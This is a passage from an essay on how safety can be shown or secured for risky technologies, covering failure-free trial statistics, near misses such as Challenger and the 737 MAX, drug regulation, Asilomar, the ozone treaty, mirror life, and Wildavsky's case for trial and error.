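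Neither a long safe record nor another accident can settle the argument, because Perrow said that such systems must sometimes fail but not how often, and his opponents never promised perfection. A fair test would choose organisations without knowing their records, measure both their complexity and their safety practices, and then count their serious incidents over many years. Perrow would be right if the complex ones failed more often even when well run, and the Berkeley researchers would be right if good practices removed the difference. Frederick Wolf (2001) tried part of this test on oil refineries and petrochemical plants, and found that more complex plants had more accidental releases of hazardous substances. That supports Perrow about small accidents, but is weaker evidence on whether well-run plants can avoid very large ones.

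### How much safety a test can prove

Engineers can use the same calculation as for the 81 years without a nuclear war to find how many trials without a failure, n, they need to show that a machine's failure rate is below p. At 95 per cent confidence, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small. Showing that a machine fails less than once in a thousand uses therefore takes about 3,000 uses with no failures.

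American nuclear power shows how slowly such evidence builds up. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, in very roughly 4,500 years of reactor operation. That record can rule out a rate above about one meltdown in 1,500 reactor-years. But with more than 90 reactors running, a rate just below that would still mean a meltdown about every sixteen years. The record is consistent with both Perrow's view and his critics' views.

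*Driving to Safety* by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016) applies the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

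That is the most favourable case, because it assumes nobody dies. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. The same hundred cars would take 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by driving them before selling them. They called for new ways of testing and for rules that could change as the evidence came in.

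Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has nearly reached the 275 million miles. It reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It drove most of those miles while running a taxi service, so much of the evidence came from using the technology rather than testing it beforehand.

However, Waymo's miles do not meet the formula's condition, because they include a death. *Data*, a newspaper article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes the fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was struck by another car. Nothing in that account suggests the Waymo was at fault, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes deaths that the driver did not cause. With one death, a company needs about 435 million miles to reach the same conclusion. Waymo's comparison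 also covers only city streets, while the human rate in the calculation includes motorways.

Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner. Waymo says its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. The company has an interest in that result, but independent research supports the general finding. IIHS, the insurers' research institute, found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. Waymo's cars still haven't driven enough miles for a separate analysis of deaths. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths too, unless the cars have a rare fault that kills people without first causing many injuries.

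For some technologies, it would take too long to confirm by testing that they are reliable enough. Aviation's standard for a critical function such as flight control is no more than one failure in a billion hours (Levy and Perl, *Bounding the Black Box*, 2026). Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy that only just met the standard would run for more than a million years on average before it failed, and ten thousand copies running together would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

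Butler and Finelli of NASA also asked whether programmers could shorten the wait by fixing each fault they found and projecting the improvement forward. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would meet the standard after 23 corrections. But the remaining faults would appear so rarely that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

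One exception is a program that receives only one input a day in normal use. If engineers can test ten inputs a second, they can simulate the required experience in little more than a year. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) also argues that reliability can be measured in at least one useful case, but accepts that measuring it will often be impractical. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* finds that engineers can scientifically justify only fairly modest claims about reliability.

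Aircraft makers therefore rely on careful design, reviews and backup systems as well as testing. Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft crash has been blamed on a failure of software certified under the industry's main standard. That impressive record depends on a narrow meaning of failure. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software did what its designers had specified, but they had let it act on a single sensor, which gave false readings in both crashes.

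Near misses offer a partial way around the statistical limit. Suppose every collision begins with two aircraft passing too close, and one close pass in a thousand ends in a collision. To show that the risk of collision is below one in a billion flights, an airline would only have to show that close passes happen less than once in a million flights. That takes 3 million flights without a close pass, instead of 3 billion without a collision. But the airline has to know the one-in-a-thousand figure, which comes either from past collisions or from a model that may be wrong.

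### How a lucky escape can mislead

Whether people learn from a near miss depends on whether they see it as a failure that luck prevented or as a success. In one experiment from Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants judged a manager who had made questionable decisions on an unmanned space mission. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and others that only luck had saved it. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one who failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

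In another experiment, participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover and decided whether to drive on when a storm might damage it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. Everyone had the same forecast and the same information about what a severe storm could do, but the danger seemed smaller to those who knew about the earlier storms.

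Each escape is some evidence that the danger is low, so taking comfort from it can be reasonable. People go wrong when they give that evidence too much weight or ignore how close the escape was. In later experiments, some about hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that near misses could also make people more careful if the description made clear how easily they could have come to harm. The experiments mostly used imaginary choices with little at stake, so they show a tendency but not how strong it would be in a real control room.

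The space shuttle *Challenger* is the best-known real case. Its booster rockets came in sections, with rubber O-rings in the joints to keep hot gas from escaping. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten into one of the rings, which the designers had not meant to erode at all. Damage kept appearing, but because the shuttles returned safely, managers gradually came to treat it as an acceptable risk. Some spoke of a safety factor of three, because the gas had eaten only about a third of the way through a ring. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, objected that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through, nobody should call that a safety margin.

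On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised NASA not to launch in the cold expected the next morning. They feared the rings would be too stiff to seal the joints. The coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), had caused some of the worst damage, but a launch at 75°F had also caused damage, so the managers saw no clear pattern. Under pressure from NASA, the company's managers overruled their engineers. The next day *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

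The managers had looked mainly at the flights with damage. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster compared those flights with the undamaged ones. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300. The commission chose its dividing line after the event, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was, but the pattern should still have been enough to delay a launch.

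The 24 successful flights should have been much less reassuring, because by the formula for failure-free trials they ruled out only a risk above about 12 per cent per flight. Feynman reported that some NASA managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights.

The second was *Columbia*, which broke up in February 2003 after a piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. Understanding Society describes how senior managers had dismissed the strike as something that had often happened before. Before both disasters, NASA had warnings from earlier flights on which nobody died, but the people in charge took those safe returns as evidence that the problem wasn't dangerous.

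### When a small failure can stand in for a large one

People can learn from a small failure what they would otherwise learn from a disaster if the failure has the same mechanism, happens early enough, and becomes known to people who are free and willing to act. Premise 4 is wrong about technologies that meet all three conditions, including most of modern aviation, but right about those that cannot meet all three.

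A test can mislead people badly when it does not reproduce the way a technology fails in use. In the early 1950s, engineers repeatedly pressurized part of the cabin of the Comet, the first jet airliner, and it survived the equivalent of more than 15,000 flights. Yet in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after about 1,290 and 900 flights. The engineers had earlier put the test section under unusually high pressure, which strengthened the metal around its windows and made it stronger than the cabins passengers flew in. Investigators found the weakness by putting a whole Comet in a tank of water and pressurizing it until it burst.

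Minor accidents can differ from serious ones in the same way. According to *Data*, 40 per cent of the collisions involving Waymo's cars in Phoenix changed the car's speed by less than one mile an hour. Engineers can learn from these collisions how to prevent minor damage, but probably not much about fatal crashes. Governments likewise learned from false nuclear alarms about faulty chips and misplaced test tapes, but little about how to stop a nuclear war once it had started.

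A warning can also come too late. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, a different crew encountered the same fault on the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them regain control, and they landed safely. Their written report left out important details, and mechanics returned the aircraft to service overnight. It crashed the next morning with 189 people on board. The United crew's escape came six weeks before the TWA crash, and Davis-Besse's came eighteen months before Three Mile Island. Both intervals would have been long enough to act if someone had passed on the warning. Where harm doubles every few days, as in an epidemic, six weeks' warning may be too short.

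A timely and accurate warning is useless if nobody acts on it. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came in March 2019. The FAA was also slow to act before January 2025, when an Army helicopter collided with an airliner landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found in the airport's records that between October 2021 and December 2024, a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times, including 85 times when they were much closer. The FAA had access to that information before the collision but restricted helicopter flights near the airport only afterward.

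## Rules made before the first disaster

Premise 5 is that foresight can, with tolerable sacrifices, do better than waiting for a disaster. This is hard to test because, when nothing goes wrong, precautions may have prevented a disaster or there may never have been one coming. The cases of drugs, genetic engineering and the ozone layer are better evidence than most, because people recorded what they feared and later learned more about the danger.

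### Approval before sale

American companies cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The rule is preventive, since it applies to drugs that have not yet hurt anyone, but Congress wrote it in response to disasters.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early treatment for bacterial infections, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is sweet and poisonous. The company checked the taste, smell and appearance of its "Elixir Sulfanilamide" but not its safety, because no law required a safety test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. A cheap test on a few animals would have shown that the product was poisonous. Inspectors could seize it only because it was mislabeled, since "elixir" meant a liquid containing alcohol and this one had none. In 1938 Congress required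 companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

That requirement prevented a much larger disaster in the United States. Thalidomide, a sleeping pill that many women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and later in dozens of other countries. When an American company applied to sell it in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly sent the application back because she found the safety evidence inadequate. A British report of nerve damage in patients added to her doubts, and she asked whether the drug could harm a fetus. By the time the German maker withdrew it in November 1961, thalidomide had caused severe defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA counted 17 such babies in the United States, where the American company had given doctors samples to try.

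Kelsey had not predicted the birth defects, but she didn't need to, because the company had to show that the drug was safe and could not. Congress had written that rule after a poisoning, and it protected people from a quite different harm. This is good evidence that prevention can work even when nobody knows what will go wrong.

The evidence for the next law is more mixed. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating drug prices and advertising, but his bill made little progress until the public heard about thalidomide. Congress then passed it unanimously in 1962. Most importantly, the law newly required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. That requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because thalidomide did help people sleep.

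Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated the cost of the 1962 law. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. He estimated that patients lost much more because effective drugs never appeared than they saved by not buying useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all drug purchases. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, adds that developing a new drug cost an estimated $24 million by 1976, ten to twenty times as much as in the early 1960s.

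Economists who compared the United States with Britain found that British companies also got fewer new drugs for their research money, though the decline was less steep. That suggests the American law caused only part of the decline in the United States. Chemists may have already made the easier discoveries, and thalidomide had frightened companies everywhere. But Britain is an imperfect comparison because its government also tightened its checks on drugs after thalidomide.

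Peltzman also inferred much of a drug's value from what people bought, although patients and doctors often cannot tell whether a drug works. After 1962 the FDA reviewed more than 3,400 medicines introduced since 1938 and found about 1,050 of them ineffective, including some that doctors had prescribed for years. His estimate of the waste avoided may therefore be too low, but this does not undermine his central point that patients suffer when good drugs arrive late or never.

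The COVID-19 vaccines show how harmful delay can be. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that their accelerated approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". Regulators still required trials on tens of thousands of volunteers, but they saved time by reviewing results as they arrived, and manufacturers made doses before knowing whether the vaccines worked. At least in an emergency, regulators and manufacturers could avoid much of the delay without giving up the testing.

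### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after another biologist phoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes the general fear that altered *E. coli* might spread cancer from person to person. Nobody could rule this out, though there was no evidence that it would happen.

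In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses. Biologists seem to have complied. The following February about 140 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the main principle that containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. For riskier work, biologists would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and sealed rooms kept at low air pressure so that air leaked in rather than out. They would not do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these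 principles into detailed guidelines in 1976.

Biologists then tested whether the containment was necessary, working in a high-security laboratory. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which hardly ever became infected. Meanwhile, ordinary laboratories reported no illness from recombinant DNA. The authorities relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards, until most experiments needed only routine precautions.

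The particular fears that led to the moratorium were therefore mistaken, as far as anyone can tell. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. But the delays were modest. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and some research on tumour viruses waited several years. Bacteria were making human insulin by 1978, and diabetics in the United States could buy it from 1982. Given what biologists knew in 1974, it was reasonable to accept these delays in order to investigate a possible new way of spreading cancer.

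Asilomar shows that people can impose restrictions early and remove them when the evidence improves. It does not show that experts can recognise real dangers in advance, because these dangers apparently weren't real. The participants also had good reasons to cooperate, since they wanted to continue their research and feared that politicians would otherwise write stricter rules. They mostly did not address deliberate misuse. During the same years the Soviet government was building a secret programme to engineer germs as weapons, which no voluntary moratorium could have stopped.

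### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as a safety improvement. Refrigerators at the time used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. CFCs were not poisonous or flammable, and they hardly reacted with anything.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs, because they are so stable, would drift upwards for years until they reached the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms, then loses that oxygen to another atom and can repeat the process. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way. Ozone blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops, so a large loss would harm people everywhere.

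Molina and Rowland had laboratory measurements of the reactions, and other scientists had found CFCs building up in the air, but nobody had observed any resulting loss of ozone. The United States still banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, because manufacturers had cheap substitutes. American expert panels later lowered their estimate of the eventual ozone loss, from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984.

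In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Existing models did not include reactions on ice particles in polar clouds that greatly speed up ozone destruction. Molina and Rowland had identified the chemicals responsible eleven years earlier, but nobody had predicted where the damage would first appear or how fast it would grow.

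In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists published the measurements that firmly linked the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine only after the signing. The treaty called for regular scientific reviews, and within five years governments had tightened it to end nearly all CFC production in rich countries by 1996. Poorer countries received financial help and more time to comply.

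The protocol was partly a response to a failure, since the ozone hole already existed. But the hole had done little harm to people by then, and governments acted before the worst of the damage. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that two thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. Governments would almost certainly have acted before then, so the treaty itself prevented less damage than the simulation shows. But even a delay of ten or twenty years would have been serious, because the most common CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years.

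A 1997 study for the Canadian government put the worldwide cost of the protocol at $235 billion up to 2060. It estimated savings of $459 billion from less damage to fisheries, crops and materials, not counting any effect on health. Of these three cases, ozone best supports premise 5, because the predicted danger was real and preventing it cost much less than the damage would have.

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture how lucky people had been. Bromine is almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine, atom for atom. If manufacturers had used bromine instead, he said, an ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it. Molina and Rowland's warning came in time partly because industry had unknowingly chosen the less destructive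 chemical.

### Collingridge's dilemma

When refrigerator makers adopted CFCs around 1930, they could have switched to another gas at little cost, but nobody knew of a reason to. By 1974, when chemists found that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, factories were making hundreds of thousands of tons a year and industries depended on the chemicals.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot yet predict its effects. By the time they understand the effects, so many people have built their work and habits around it that change is slow and expensive. His example is a British royal commission that studied the motor car early in the twentieth century and judged the car's most serious problem to be the dust it raised from untarred roads.

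Collingridge thought people should choose technologies whose mistakes show up early and are easy to correct, rather than try to predict better. That advice favours trial and error for most technologies, but it counts against any technology whose first mistake would be irreversible. His dilemma is less severe when people can infer a danger from well-established facts before anyone has built the technology. Many biologists believe they can do this for mirror life.

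### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. Other molecules in the body have to fit these shapes, and a mirror-image molecule often doesn't fit. For example, people can taste mirror-image glucose but cannot digest it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Chemists already make mirror molecules, some of which could become long-lasting drugs because the body struggles to break them down. A mirror organism would consist entirely of such molecules, and nobody has made one.

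In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that doing so would be safe. Some of the 38 scientists had long hoped to create them, and most had initially doubted that the risks were serious. The group estimated that the necessary techniques were at least a decade away.

Evolution cannot produce a mirror bacterium because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once. But biologists might build one by learning to make an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts, then repeating the process with mirror-image parts. A mirror bacterium could probably find food outside the laboratory. Some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and ordinary *E. coli* can live on these alone, so a mirror version could too.

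The scientists mainly fear that such a bacterium would have few enemies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and the lining of the gut, and the immune system usually kills them. It recognises invaders partly by cutting their proteins into pieces, but experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them.

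The group thinks Asilomar's graded containment would not solve the problem. Biologists could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but the bacteria might evolve out of that dependence, or someone might make a mistake. Once a safe version existed, removing its safeguards would be comparatively easy. Physical containment can also fail. In 1978, after smallpox had disappeared everywhere else, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died after catching it in the building where she worked, which housed a smallpox laboratory. Doctors stopped that outbreak with quarantine and vaccination. Antibiotics might protect some people from mirror bacteria, but no one could treat every forest and field with them.

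The evidence for these steps varies. Researchers have tested how mirror proteins behave and what *E. coli* can live on, but they can only infer how a whole mirror bacterium would fare in a body or a forest. The group says only that it "cannot rule out" deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. That would be a poor reason to give up something valuable, but people would give up very little here, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. The group therefore wants to bar attempts to create mirror life or a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, but leave most research on mirror molecules and synthetic cells unrestricted.

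Some specialists are less convinced. At a 2026 workshop of the US National Academies, speakers argued that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-copying mirror organism, and that it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article from kz24.news, reports that British government advisers have doubts too, because the mirror structure that hides a bacterium from the immune system could also hamper some of the ways bacteria infect cells. That would matter less if Adamala and colleagues are right that a bacterium needs no special means of attack once the immune system fails to stop it.

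This disagreement will be harder to settle than the one over recombinant DNA. In the 1970s biologists could test the feared bacteria on mice in a sealed laboratory, but nobody can run the equivalent experiment without creating mirror life. Adamala and colleagues propose studying how the immune system responds to mirror molecules instead. Such studies could raise or lower estimates of the danger, but they cannot show how a whole organism would behave. If the fear is mistaken, a ban may last much longer than the Asilomar rules did.

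Governments have begun to act anyway. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bars federal money for experiments that make germs more dangerous, and a footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. The policy leaves large gaps, since stopping privately funded work would require new legislation and people are generally still allowed to design dangerous organisms on a computer as long as they don't build them. Funding agencies have until January 2027 to write detailed rules.

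A ban in one country would not be enough, since a laboratory anywhere could make the first mirror bacterium. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a report by the think tank RAND, which urges the United States to begin by working with China and other scientific powers. RAND's researchers reject reactive rules because containment may become impossible after the first successful experiment. They also expect few reliable early warnings, so they doubt that governments could adapt their rules along the way. Specialists met in Singapore on 28 September 2026 to discuss the problem, according to the same Russian-language article.

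### Taking dangerous steps slowly

People who go ahead with a risky technology do not have to learn everything from full-scale failures. They can leave a safety margin, contain the experiment, begin with a few people, and decide beforehand which results would make them stop.

A safety margin protects against a wrong estimate of a danger's size, but not against a misunderstanding of how the danger works. In March 2006 researchers in London gave six healthy men the first human doses of TGN1412, a drug that acts on the immune system. The dose was one five-hundredth of the amount that monkeys had tolerated. But the drug affected human immune cells in a way that it did not affect monkeys', and all six men fell critically ill within hours, though they survived. The researchers had dosed the men about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before anyone understood how ill the first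 man was. European regulators later advised researchers to wait longer between dosing the first volunteers.

Introducing a product in small steps can greatly reduce the harm it does. Suppose a new drug seriously injures one patient in 50, but nobody knows this yet. If a company sells it to a million people at once, it injures about 20,000. If doctors instead give it to 10 people, then 100, then 1,000, and stop after the first group in which anyone is injured, it injures about four people on average. The doctors would almost certainly discover the danger by the end of the third group.

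Rare harms can go unnoticed even when a technology is introduced in small steps. If no one is injured in a trial of 3,000 people, the risk of injury could still be one in a thousand, which would mean a thousand injuries among a million patients.

Slow harms are even harder to catch. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage. Researchers didn't connect it with a rare cancer in some of the daughters until 1971, when those daughters were in their teens or early twenties. No practical trial would have lasted that long. Small steps also offer little protection against anything that copies itself, since releasing one bacterium may be enough to start an epidemic.

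People also need to decide in advance what would make them stop, because it is easy to excuse a bad result afterwards, as NASA's managers did with the shuttle's damaged O-rings. In large drug trials, researchers usually write down their stopping rules before they begin, and an independent committee checks the results as they come in. The new American policy has a similar rule for experiments with germs. If researchers find that their work may be making a germ more dangerous in a way the policy forbids, they must halt at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose federal research money for up to five years. AI developers have published similar conditions for stopping work on their own systems.

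Such conditions are of little use if they are vague. In *More tedium to call out*, the virologist Wain-Hobson discusses a test that Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall propose for dangerous experiments. They ask whether the research addresses a serious threat, whether suitable experts have weighed its benefits and risks, and whether those risks can be minimised. They conclude that creating mirror organisms fails the test. Wain-Hobson agrees, but complains that they have long defended experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which he thinks also fail it.

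## What is lost when trial and error is given up

Stopping rules and small first trials let people keep using a technology while they watch for harm. Aaron Wildavsky objected to a stricter rule, that nobody should try a technology until it has been shown to be safe. He called this "trial without error" and argued that it would make people less safe.

### Wildavsky's argument

Four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky wrote to the editor of *American Scientist* to explain why he still stood by his article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". His *Trial Without Error* (1979) rests on the claim that "Without error there is no learning". Scientists make progress by finding out which theories fail, and voters by throwing out officials who govern badly. Engineers' first models are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people find faults in the early ones. If nobody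 may build the first models until they are safe, the better ones that would have followed will never be built. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test, and he was probably right, since exploding boilers killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century before engineers agreed on how to build and inspect them.

Wildavsky also thought nobody could meet the demand to prevent mistakes in advance. People can foresee a danger from experience or from theory, and when the experience would be too dangerous, only theory is left. Häfele had said much the same about reactors six years earlier, but Wildavsky drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that theory can supply an endless list of dangers, most of which will never happen, and that people who guard against them all use up the money and skill they would need to recover from the ones they missed.

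A long list of imaginary dangers is a reason to give up prevention only if people cannot tell which dangers are the most likely. Suppose planners can think of 1,000 dangers, of which five are real. Guarding against each danger costs $1 billion, and each real disaster would do $50 billion of damage. Guarding against all 1,000 would cost $1 trillion and prevent $250 billion of damage, so people would do better to let the disasters happen and repair the damage. But if the planners can rank the dangers well enough to put the five real ones among the top fifty, they can prevent the same damage for $50 billion.

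Wildavsky doubted that people could foresee what was coming. In a radio interview, Phillips's *Aaron Wildavsky*, he said he had looked for any important development that somebody had predicted in his lifetime, such as computers, nuclear warfare or feminism, and had found none. That is too strong, because Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, three years after Wildavsky was born, and saw that it might lead to bombs. Molina and Rowland also warned correctly in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Still, it is much harder to know at the time which of a hundred worried scientists to believe than to pick out the good predictions afterwards.

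Refusing a new technology also leaves people with the dangers of the old one. If Waymo's cars injure as few people as the company's figures suggest, human drivers would injure more people every year that regulators waited for proof about deaths. Wildavsky made a similar comparison for nuclear power, asking which other affordable source of energy was safer. He added that poor people would suffer most if energy became more expensive.

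He also made a good technical complaint to Phillips, that regulators now add a safety margin at every step of a calculation that may have two hundred steps. Engineers used to estimate the greatest load a bridge would carry and then multiply it once, by ten or more. Doubling the estimate at only ten steps makes the final figure 1,024 times too high, and readers can't tell how large the danger really is. Exaggerating at every step does work when the result still rules out the danger, as it did when physicists asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They would have learned very little if the exaggerated result had left ignition possible.

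### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky turned these arguments into a theory about two strategies. Anticipation means predicting dangers and blocking them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, "learning to bounce back". Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* quotes this definition. For example, a government that stockpiles a vaccine against one germ relies on anticipation, while a country with many laboratories that could make a vaccine against almost any germ has resilience and doesn't have to guess which germ will come.

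Wildavsky's best example is AIDS. Nobody foresaw the disease, so nobody could have prepared a remedy, but the biotechnology industry provided general tools for fighting it. Biologists had built that industry on the recombinant DNA methods that worried them at Asilomar. Even so, about fifteen years passed between the first reports in 1981 and the drug combinations that kept most treated patients alive, and more than 40 million people have now died of the disease. Wildavsky's theory still counts this as a recovery because it considers humanity as a whole rather than the individuals who died.

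Resilience takes wealth, knowledge and organisation, and Wildavsky liked to say that richer is safer. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, gives American death rates that fit this. Annual deaths fell from about 1,620 per 100,000 people at the start of the twentieth century to 840 in 2003, and deaths from tuberculosis fell from 185 to 0.3. But much of this decline came from using wealth to pay for sewers, clean water and vaccines, which prevent disease.

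The same problem affects his comparison of two earthquakes. One near Los Angeles in 1971 killed about 65 people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua, Nicaragua, the next year killed thousands. The comparison exaggerates what wealth can do, because the Managua earthquake struck directly beneath the city centre. Los Angeles also had strict building codes, which Californians had written after earlier earthquakes. The codes were a form of anticipation, but people had learned what to put in them by trial and error, and could afford to follow them because they were rich.

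Reviewers accepted the broad link between wealth and safety but doubted the details. Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, noted that people in Utah lived much longer than people in richer Nevada, so more money does not always improve health in a country that is already rich. Wildavsky had also reasoned that since society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, replied that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, often through the kind of public monitoring that Wildavsky's policies would have cut back. Longer lives are also weak evidence about how bad the worst case could be.

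### The part and the whole

Under Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice," a whole stays stable only if its parts take risks and some of them fail. When a restaurant goes bankrupt, its rivals learn something and its customers can eat elsewhere. If a government rescues every failing firm, the economy loses its ability to adapt. Wildavsky also noted that backups protect a system only if one can fail without bringing down the others.

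The best reply to Wildavsky is that his own rule justifies letting parts fail only for the sake of the whole, so it cannot justify risking the whole. Recovery requires survivors who still have the resources to recover, and no amount of wealth would help people recover from extinction. Short makes a milder version of this point when he worries that environmental damage may be approaching a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible.

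Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In his letter he wanted to guard against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils and deal with the rest as they came. He would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry, because he did not want the country to depend on one source.

He attached conditions, however, telling Phillips that people should prevent a danger when they know what will happen, how and when it will happen, and what to do about it without making things worse. Taken literally, those conditions are far too strict, because a danger that nobody has met before will almost never satisfy them. Frances Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects, so by this test she should have let it go on sale.

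Wildavsky and Bostrom therefore disagree about what to do while people are still ignorant. Wildavsky treats ignorance as a reason to try things, because a wrong guess does limited damage and somebody learns from it, while Bostrom thinks it calls for caution, because nobody learns from a wrong guess about a terminal harm. Each is right about the harms he has in mind, and Wildavsky's kind is much more common.

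### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues on logical grounds against the strong form of the Precautionary Principle. The weak form, which governments agreed to in the 1992 Rio Declaration, states only that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong form, which environmentalists set out in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

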